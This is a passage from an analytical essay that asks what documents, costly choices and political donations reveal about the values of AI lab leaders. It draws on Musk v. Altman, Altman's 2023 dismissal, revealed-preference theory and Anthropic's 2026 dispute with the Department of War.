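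The size of the stake by itself is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2017, because any co-founder who stayed would probably be very rich by now, whatever their reasons. The journal and the deposition establish that money was one of his reasons. They don't show how he would choose between money and OpenAI's mission, because in 2017 he believed a for-profit company would serve both.

### Musk's wish for control

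The exhibits are as informative about Musk, who brought the case. Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails from August and September 2017 about who would run the proposed company. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later sat on OpenAI's board, told him that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks). Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

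Sutskever then offered Musk three board seats, with one each for Altman, Brockman and himself. Musk asked to appoint four members, which would have given him a majority rather than half the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly", since he wanted the board to grow to about 12 people.

Brockman and Sutskever doubted that Musk's control would change. They wrote to him that he claimed not to want control over the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown "absolute control is extremely important to you". They were bargaining with him, so their description is not neutral. But they had a good argument that if a founder won't share control of a small company, outsiders have little reason to expect him to share it once the company is powerful. The proposed split would have given Musk just over 51% of the shares and each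 of the other three 11%, so they were prepared to let him own most of the company but not control it indefinitely.

When they refused, Musk ended the talks, and in February 2018 he left the board. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, which someone interested only in control would have had less reason to do. He also wanted to be in charge because he feared that Hassabis and Google would get to AGI first. He wrote about this fear often in his emails, and it explains most of what he did about as well as a desire for power would.

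OpenAI also alleges that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI when discussing succession. These are an opponent's recollections of a conversation, so they deserve much less weight than Musk's own emails.

Control mattered to Altman too. In the same September email, Brockman and Sutskever told him they didn't understand why the CEO title was so important to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. His original plan, from June 2015, named five people, including himself and Musk, to decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all." Neither man proposed in any of these plans to ask anyone outside a small board.

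### What the verdict decided

Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when the jury found that he had sued too late. The jury deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). For the claims to be in time, the harm had to date from after August 2021 for one, November 2021 for another and August 2022 for the last, according to Mutesatechlink's *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

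The jury therefore never decided whether Altman or Brockman broke a promise or lied. Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' group, complains in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* that the case left the main questions unanswered. It would be wrong to say that the verdict cleared the two men, or that they escaped on a technicality and must have done it.

Observers may still learn a little about concealment from the verdict. The judge had explained in January that the time limit for suing over fraud starts to run when the victim discovers the deception or should have discovered it. If the jurors reasoned in a similar way about the claims before them, they thought that Musk could have seen by 2021 what OpenAI was becoming. That would be some evidence against Musk's allegation that the deception lasted until 2023, but it has no bearing on what Brockman meant in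 November 2017.

### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. OpenAI reinstated him within days.

The staff letter is weaker evidence about Altman's character than the number of signatures suggests. The board's complaint was about how he dealt with the board, which few of the signers had ever seen. Many of them also owned shares they were about to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. They may have admired him as well, but even employees who thought the board was right about his candour had good reasons to sign. Sutskever himself signed three days after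 voting to dismiss him.

Sutskever explained his vote under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. At other directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He had also written a critical memo about Brockman. Most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of her accounts with the people involved, and said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. When he testified, he ran a competing AI company and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so he had reasons both to damage it and to protect it.

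Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview (not under oath) that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the old board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary doesn't address whether he had been candid. A board isn't always obliged to dismiss a leader who misleads it, so the review and the original complaint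 could both be right. OpenAI never published a full report. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes reporting in which some board members said that doubts about the report's integrity could make another investigation necessary.

Altman has answered the criticism several times, but not point by point. When the review ended, he apologised for not handling a dispute with a director "with more grace and care". In January 2025 he called the affair a big failure of governance by "well-meaning people, myself included". In these statements he admits to poor conduct in a conflict, but not to dishonesty.

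In 2026, the journalist Ronan Farrow published a long profile of Altman in the New Yorker. In an interview about it, Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the host said Farrow sensed that people had become much more willing to talk about Altman's ability to stretch the truth. They might have become more willing because they feared him less or because criticising him had become fashionable, so the change does not show that he had become less truthful.

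Some of the most useful testimony comes from people who speak against their usual side. thezvi, a frequent critic of Altman's candour, finds Altman's version of the split with Musk more accurate than Musk's. Zilis, who has several children with Musk and was represented by his lawyers, testified that she had worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Field and Lopatto (2026) also reported a private text she sent Altman after his dismissal, telling him that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost". That text makes it harder to dismiss her worry about the deal as loyalty to Musk.

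### How accurate are people who know someone well?

Psychologists have studied how well acquaintances judge each other, mostly among ordinary people with nothing at stake. In 2010 Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined 263 samples covering about 44,000 people whom others had rated. These ratings predicted job performance and academic results considerably better than people's ratings of themselves. Raters who saw a person frequently were somewhat more accurate, but only those who were close to the person were much more accurate. A director who sees the chief executive at board meetings may therefore know the executive less well than the number of meetings suggests.

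Closeness helped least with traits that sound like praise or blame, such as agreeableness, and honesty is probably one of them. Still, Erik Helzer and colleagues found in 2014 that friends, relatives and acquaintances agreed to some extent about a person's moral character, both with one another and with the person they were rating. But people who agree can all be mistaken, especially if they have talked to each other.

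How much raters like someone also affects their ratings. In a 2010 paper, Daniel Leising and colleagues called one form of this the "letter of recommendation effect": people asked to nominate someone to describe them tend to choose someone who likes them, and people who like them describe them more favourably. Company-approved profiles and lists of referees have the same bias, while a plaintiff's witness list is biased towards critics. None of these studies involved raters with billions of dollars or a lawsuit at stake, so loyalty and rivalry probably distort testimony about AI leaders more than they distort ratings in a laboratory.

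Several independent raters are much better than one. Two acquaintances' ratings of the same person typically correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.5. If the correlation is r, the reliability of an average over k independent raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4, a single rater has a reliability of 0.4 and four have (4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.73. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. So much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati that it counts for not much more than two raters, though it may read like a summary of several colleagues' experience. The complaint that Brockman and Sutskever made in 2017 about Altman's changing reasons adds more, since it predates the memo by six years and arose in a different dispute, but it is not fully independent because Sutskever was a source of both. Relations were also bad on all sides in 2017. Zilis reported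 that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found their messages inconsistent too.

### Motives and candour, more than final goals

Records like these are most useful for forecasting how a leader will treat partners. For example, Altman's messages to Musk in 2018 and 2019, the directors' complaints and Sutskever's testimony should together lower our estimate of how likely Altman would be to tell a major partner the full terms of a restructuring before it took effect. Similarly, the 2017 emails should lower our estimate of how likely Musk would be to fund a lab for years without being able to control it. Such forecasts can draw on documents from both sides showing how these people treated each other.

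We can learn much less from the same records about what any of these people would do with a superhuman AI and no rivals. When they wrote about their ultimate aims, they were usually writing to someone whose money or approval they needed. In August 2018 Altman told Musk that he wasn't "doing this for the money anyway" and planned to take no shares in the new company. In 2023 Musk, replying to Altman's complaint about his public attacks on OpenAI, wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Both may have been sincere, but these private messages are still weak evidence of their final goals, because people with other goals could easily have written the same things.

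## Choices made at a cost

Choices to give up money, customers or power are harder to fake than words. Economists have the most developed theory of what such choices reveal about a person's values.

### Revealed preference and commitment

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying what consumers want by watching what they buy, without asking about their feelings. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they prefer the first. Economists call a preference inferred from such a choice a *revealed preference*.

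The inference works only if the person is consistent. Samuelson's condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks x when they could have had y must never pick y when they could have had x. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p, when basket y would have cost no more:

p · y ≤ p · x

If the shopper later buys y at prices q, then x must have become the more expensive basket:

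q · x > q · y

A lab head who delays one launch in March to run a safety test, then launches another model in June without the test, may seem to break this condition only because her options changed. By June, a rival may have moved up its own launch, or her lab may have been running out of money. Leaders rarely face the same big decision twice, so observers can seldom detect an inconsistency or confirm a stable preference.

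In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen disputed the deeper assumption that people choose what makes them better off. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you feel sympathy, and stopping it will make you feel better too. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and would act to stop it, you have a commitment. People with commitments may choose something they expect to leave them worse off, so we can't infer their welfare from their choices.

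The sacrifices made by the people likely to control advanced AI can reveal their values, because being committed to something means being willing to make sacrifices for it. But observers may refuse to accept this evidence. Sen pointed out that an economist can define a person's interests so broadly that every possible act seems to serve them, and then nothing could count against the theory that people act only in their own interests. Someone who explains every sacrifice by a company as public relations makes the same mistake.

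Commitments can also make sensible people look inconsistent. In a later example from Sen, a guest politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but would have taken it if there had been another. Similarly, a supplier might accept a contract term offered quietly but refuse it under a public threat, because giving in would invite more threats.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Two AI researchers who wanted machines to learn human goals by watching people found a more basic problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a person by two things that nobody can observe. One is a reward function R, which assigns a score to every possible act and so represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer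 sees only the resulting behaviour π:

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work backwards to R, because for any R at all, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. In the simplest case, three very different agents act identically:

- The first has a goal and always does what serves it best.
- The second has the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst.
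- The third has no goal, and would do the same things whatever it was supposed to want.

Suppose a lab head tests every model thoroughly before release. She may care about safety and be good at her job. Her behaviour alone is also consistent with wanting to release dangerous models and failing every time, or with wanting nothing and testing out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, all three explanations above are close to the simplest possible. A sensible account of a real person probably needs a much longer program, because it has to specify the person's biases and how strong each one is. Reversing both the goal and the planner in that account also gives an equally simple one in which the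 person wants the opposite.

Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. For lab heads and officials, it seems reasonable to assume that they usually do what serves their aims, that they understand consequences someone has explained to them, and that they like money, power and approval. Without the last assumption, an observer couldn't tell which choices came at a cost to the person making them.

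A common way to formalise the first assumption is to treat people as noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. If refusing a demand is worth S to a leader and costs C, then

odds of refusing = exp(β × (S − C))

where β measures how reliably the leader follows their own preferences. Take two leaders facing a cost of $1 billion. The first values refusing at $3 billion and has a β of 1 per billion. The second values it at $5 billion but chooses more erratically, with a β of 0.5. Both have odds of about 7 to 1 of refusing, so a single refusal can't tell them apart. If the cost rises to $3 billion, the first leader's odds fall to 1 to 1 and the second's only to about 2.7 to 1. Refusals at several different prices are therefore much more informative than one.

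People also make systematic mistakes, which this formula would count as preferences. The OpenAI directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days, but nobody concludes that they wanted him back. Observers also differ in the assumptions they use to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so Western readers should be cautious about the motives they infer from the choices of Chinese lab heads.

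### The Pentagon's demand

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War and suffered for it. The case is unusually well documented because Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department had always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

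Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

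The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Lin blocked the first designation and the 27 February announcements with an injunction on 26 March, and ruled them illegal on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the second designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation 2–1, holding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

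Lin's ruling left the department free to change suppliers, and it did. By early October it had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried a BBC report. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

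### How much the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the department by 50 to 100%. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with a federal agency.

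In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. The company's estimate in court was worse, but it covered everything Hegseth had announced, while Amodei was describing the narrow legal effect of the letter Anthropic had received. Both statements could therefore be true, though Anthropic also had reasons to reassure its customers and to alarm the judge.

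Amodei's values should be judged by the loss he thought he was risking when he refused in February. The actual loss was probably much smaller than the threatened one, but he couldn't have known that at the time. The department cancelled its contracts, including a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million, but Lin's injunction stopped the wider boycott within a month. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and investors bought its shares eagerly in November.

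### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He had offered to help the department make it more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance more on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values and arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

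The refusal to allow autonomous weapons is therefore mainly evidence about Amodei's judgement and caution. A supplier with no principles might also refuse, fearing the blame if its product killed the wrong people. His refusal to allow surveillance is better evidence of principle, though Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If reliability is the reason for both limits, we should expect Anthropic to drop them once its models pass suitable tests. If it accepts autonomous weapons at that point but still refuses mass surveillance, principle will look like a much better explanation for that refusal.

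Reputation could also explain the refusal. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "a beautiful act of integrity and principle", according to Fortune (2026), and 38 employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in court. Top researchers are scarce, so their admiration is worth a lot of money. Amodei had also published an essay in January calling for a hard line against democracies' abuse of AI, and he would have looked foolish giving in a month later. Emil Michael, the department official who negotiated with him, accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations.

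But concern for its reputation explains Anthropic's behaviour less well before the dispute became public, when it had little public praise to gain from holding its position. According to Michael himself, its leaders were already talking about their "redlines" at a meeting on 4 December, weeks before the press reported on the talks. They may still have expected the story to come out, or worried about what their own staff would think.

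Hegseth instead claimed that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power" over military operations. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. Hegseth's explanation matters when estimating Amodei's willingness to give up power, because Anthropic risked money to keep a say over how others used its technology, and a leader who wanted to control that technology personally might do the same.

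The undisputed facts don't fit this explanation well. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the department had installed it. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which someone trying to control the military would be unlikely to do. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about his appetite for power, and no evidence about whether he would accept outside limits on Anthropic itself.

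A mixture of motives seems most likely, with principle influencing the decision on surveillance. The refusal is better evidence of that principle than anything Amodei has written about it, because he refused after hearing the threats.

### What other labs accepted

By late February, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes, and xAI had agreed to deploy its systems in some classified settings. Google also held a Pentagon contract, and Anthropic was the last of the four not to supply a new internal military network, according to another Fortune (2026) report. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI made a further deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly secured a "safety layer" in that deal, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was an angry competitor at the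 time, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

The leaders of the other labs may have accepted the Pentagon's terms even though they object to mass surveillance. They may have thought that existing law and their own technical safeguards gave enough protection. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Someone who believed him would see little harm in signing. A leader could also accept the terms out of respect for rules and consent, believing that voters and their representatives should decide what the armed forces do.

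OpenAI and xAI agreed to the general terms before anyone had seen what Hegseth would do to a company that refused, but OpenAI made its later deal after everyone knew. Accepting at that point is weaker evidence of indifference, since even a leader with strong objections might have given way. Evidence of indifference would be stronger if a lab had privately pressed for the same two limits and then dropped them for money, but Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

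None of the four labs opposes military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the military and all four, including Anthropic, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain. Amodei refused two uses and was proud of the others.

### What the officials' choices reveal

The officials also had a principled case. Parnell said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also made a practical argument that commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with a critical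 AI system if its maker reserves control over some lawful uses. Amodei himself accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

The majority of the D.C. Circuit panel accepted a version of this argument. It held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

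An official who cared only about democratic control of the armed forces would have had good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but much less reason to forbid every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Lin drew the same distinction and concluded that the officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public.

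Her reasoning compares the officials' conduct with what people would have done if they sincerely feared that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, then days later called it a danger to national security. Two days after writing a memo that described Anthropic as hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work. In court, its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Each of these acts would be surprising from officials who feared sabotage.

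Lin's finding of retaliation is stronger than the January ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, which established only that a jury should hear the claims. Lin decided the case itself, after concluding that no important fact was in dispute. But the government was expected to fight the ruling, and a panel of a higher court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim that the closely related parallel designation was also retaliation.

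The officials also accepted a setback, though it mostly disrupted other people's work. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the department was using it to analyse intelligence. Removing it took about two months longer than planned because it was built into so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Hegseth accepted this disruption, which suggests he cared a good deal about winning. He may have wanted to discourage other suppliers from setting limits, or he may have acted from the political hostility that Trump expressed when he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". In either case, his choice is evidence that he would punish another supplier that publicly defied him, beyond ending its contract.

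His January strategy memo left open how he would treat a limit set by a court. In the dispute, the government appealed Lin's March injunction but did not ask for an emergency order suspending it during the appeal. This is weak evidence of respect for the courts, because the department could keep removing Claude under the second designation, which was still in force.

### A cheaper sacrifice

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. He added that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

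Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits.

People sometimes give up a great deal for very little, so an act with a small effect on the world can still be good evidence of their values. But here the forecast also suggests that the sacrifice is small. If the delay barely slows the arrival of more powerful AI, it may barely slow Anthropic's own progress either, especially since its research continues. Anthropic could still lose customers by releasing a model later, but Amodei gave outsiders no figure for the loss, and they can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start on time. The same doubts apply to OpenAI's statement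 that it paused training and testing in September and that this did real harm to its competitive position.

One advantage of the delay over most promises of restraint is that it doesn't depend on anyone else. Hassabis would support a pause if every company and country joined it, and Altman and Brockman want limits that bind all labs. Anthropic acted alone and announced a start date that outsiders can ask about later. Extending the delay while a rival was overtaking it would be much better evidence.

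### Four questions about a costly choice

The answers to four questions largely determine how much a costly choice reveals.

- **How large was the cost?** The relevant figure is what the person expected to lose, so a threat counts for less if they thought it was a bluff. If Amodei had seen a one-in-three chance of losing $3 billion in revenue, he would have been risking an average of $1 billion. A billion dollars also means much less to a rich company than to one that is struggling to pay its staff.
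- **Who bore it?** Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company, so roughly nine-tenths of any fall in its value would have hurt other shareholders. An executive may be braver with investors' money than with their own, just as an official may be with a department's.
- **Did the person foresee it?** An unexpected cost shows nothing about what someone was prepared to give up. Anthropic's two limits were cheap when it first wrote them into its terms, because the department accepted them. They became good evidence only when Amodei kept them after hearing Hegseth's threats.
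- **What would a person without the value have done?** Other people in a similar position offer the best guide, though some of them may hold the value too.

The answer to the last question gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a lab head would refuse a demand like the Pentagon's even if nobody outside would ever hear about it. Perhaps 80% of leaders who would refuse in secret would also refuse in public. The share of other leaders who would refuse in public is harder to estimate. None of the three rival labs refused, so a standard rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary acceptance, gives an estimate of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%. The likelihood ratio is then 80/20 = 4.

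That is probably too high, because Anthropic stood to gain more from refusing than its rivals did. It markets itself as the careful lab, and its chief executive had just published an essay on the subject. If 40% of leaders without the value would also have refused in Anthropic's position, the ratio falls to 2. A public refusal would then raise an estimate of 20% to between 33% and 50%.

The six-week delay is weaker evidence. Suppose 75% of leaders who would make a major sacrifice to delay would announce a minor delay like this one, and 50% of other leaders would too. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the estimated probability that a leader would make the major sacrifice from 20% to 27%.

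## Political spending and charitable giving

Few leaders will face a demand like the Pentagon's, but most give money away, and much of that giving is public in the United States. Campaigns and political groups must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name, address, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200, with the date and amount of each gift.

### From donations to ideology scores

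The political scientist Adam Bonica worked out the best-known way of estimating ideology from these records in *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace* (2014). He assumed that people tend to fund candidates they agree with. In simplified form, the method gives every candidate a provisional place on a line from left to right, then puts each donor at the average position of the candidates they funded, weighted by amount:

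donor's score = sum of (amount × candidate's score) / sum of amounts

The method then moves each candidate to the average position of their donors and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing. Donors who fund the same candidates end up close together, so the method can use one scale for senators and for chief executives who have never cast a public vote.

Seth Hill and Gregory Huber checked such scores in 2017 by matching donation records to survey answers. The scores separated Democratic donors from Republican ones, but they poorly predicted which donors within each party were more liberal or conservative. Bonica replied in 2019 with evidence that the scores do predict donors' views within parties on many separate issues. Even if he is right, a left–right score is the wrong measure of views on AI policy, which divides both parties.

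Greg Brockman's score would be especially misleading. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, his largest political gift before 2025 was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Then he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group supporting Trump. With Clinton at −1 and Trump at +1, those two gifts would put him at 0.9996. Brockman says he gives to shape AI policy, not out of party loyalty, and his other large gift, to a group that funds both parties, is consistent with that.

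Adding up a group's spending by party can mislead in the same way. Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules, had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans by 22 October 2026, according to Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker page *Public First*. But $13.2 million of the Democratic total was spent on a single candidate. Excluding him, the network spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. The advertisements are also a poor guide to the donors' politics. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

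### Gifts made for access

Some donors give to gain access to politicians. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices that the attendees were donors. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

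A gift made for access shows that the donor expects to need something from the recipient, but it is little evidence of whether they agree. Altman and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, as did several other technology companies and executives. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, describes such gifts as attempts to win favour. Because so many donors gave the same amount, the gifts can't show how they differ. Brockman's $25 million to MAGA Inc. stands out more, but The Decoder suggests access and lighter regulation as possible motives for that too.

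### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Two networks of *super PACs*, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, whose parent is the nonprofit Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards.

| Donor | Announced | Paid | Whose money |
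|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, to Leading the Future | – | $25 million | Personal |
| Ben Horowitz, to Leading the Future | – | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, to Leading the Future | $50 million | $25 million | Personal |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million | $40 million | The company's, barred from elections |
| Dario Amodei, to Public First | – | $1 million | Personal, usable in elections |

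News reports often credit the first two gifts to Andreessen Horowitz, the two men's venture capital firm. But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists four payments of $12.5 million each under their names. The same tracker lists under Anthropic's name $3.15 million that Amodei and five other employees gave to Public First, because the records include each donor's employer. Readers can easily mistake these personal gifts for corporate spending.

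The sums that groups announce are also unreliable. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the tracker's latest total for the group's super PACs is $80.8 million. The Brockmans' missing $25 million may explain part of the gap, and an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't name its donors may explain more.

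AI super PACs spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts crypto and AI spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto, which leaves a similar $80 million for AI. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts outside groups' spending on congressional races at $3.69 billion, so AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of it.

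Leading the Future accounted for $37.6 million of the AI money and ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Its largest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. The group spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the candidate Leading the Future had backed most heavily, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, also lost.

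Most of its other general election money went to candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A donor trying to change who sits in Congress would spend on close races, so much of this money probably bought goodwill from candidates who were going to win anyway. The attack on Bores is far better evidence of what the network wanted, because it singled out the author of an AI law.

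### What the donors don't have to disclose

American 501(c)(4) nonprofits may campaign on issues, and to a limited extent in elections, without naming their donors. Each network has one. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that only $20 million of that total had come from Anthropic. Most of the rest came from people the public can't identify.

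Some of this money reached elections. Public First's super PACs had spent $23.3 million by 22 October, although the tracker counts only $12.9 million in donations to them. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the spring, which is close to the $10.4 million difference.

Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. The super PAC also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

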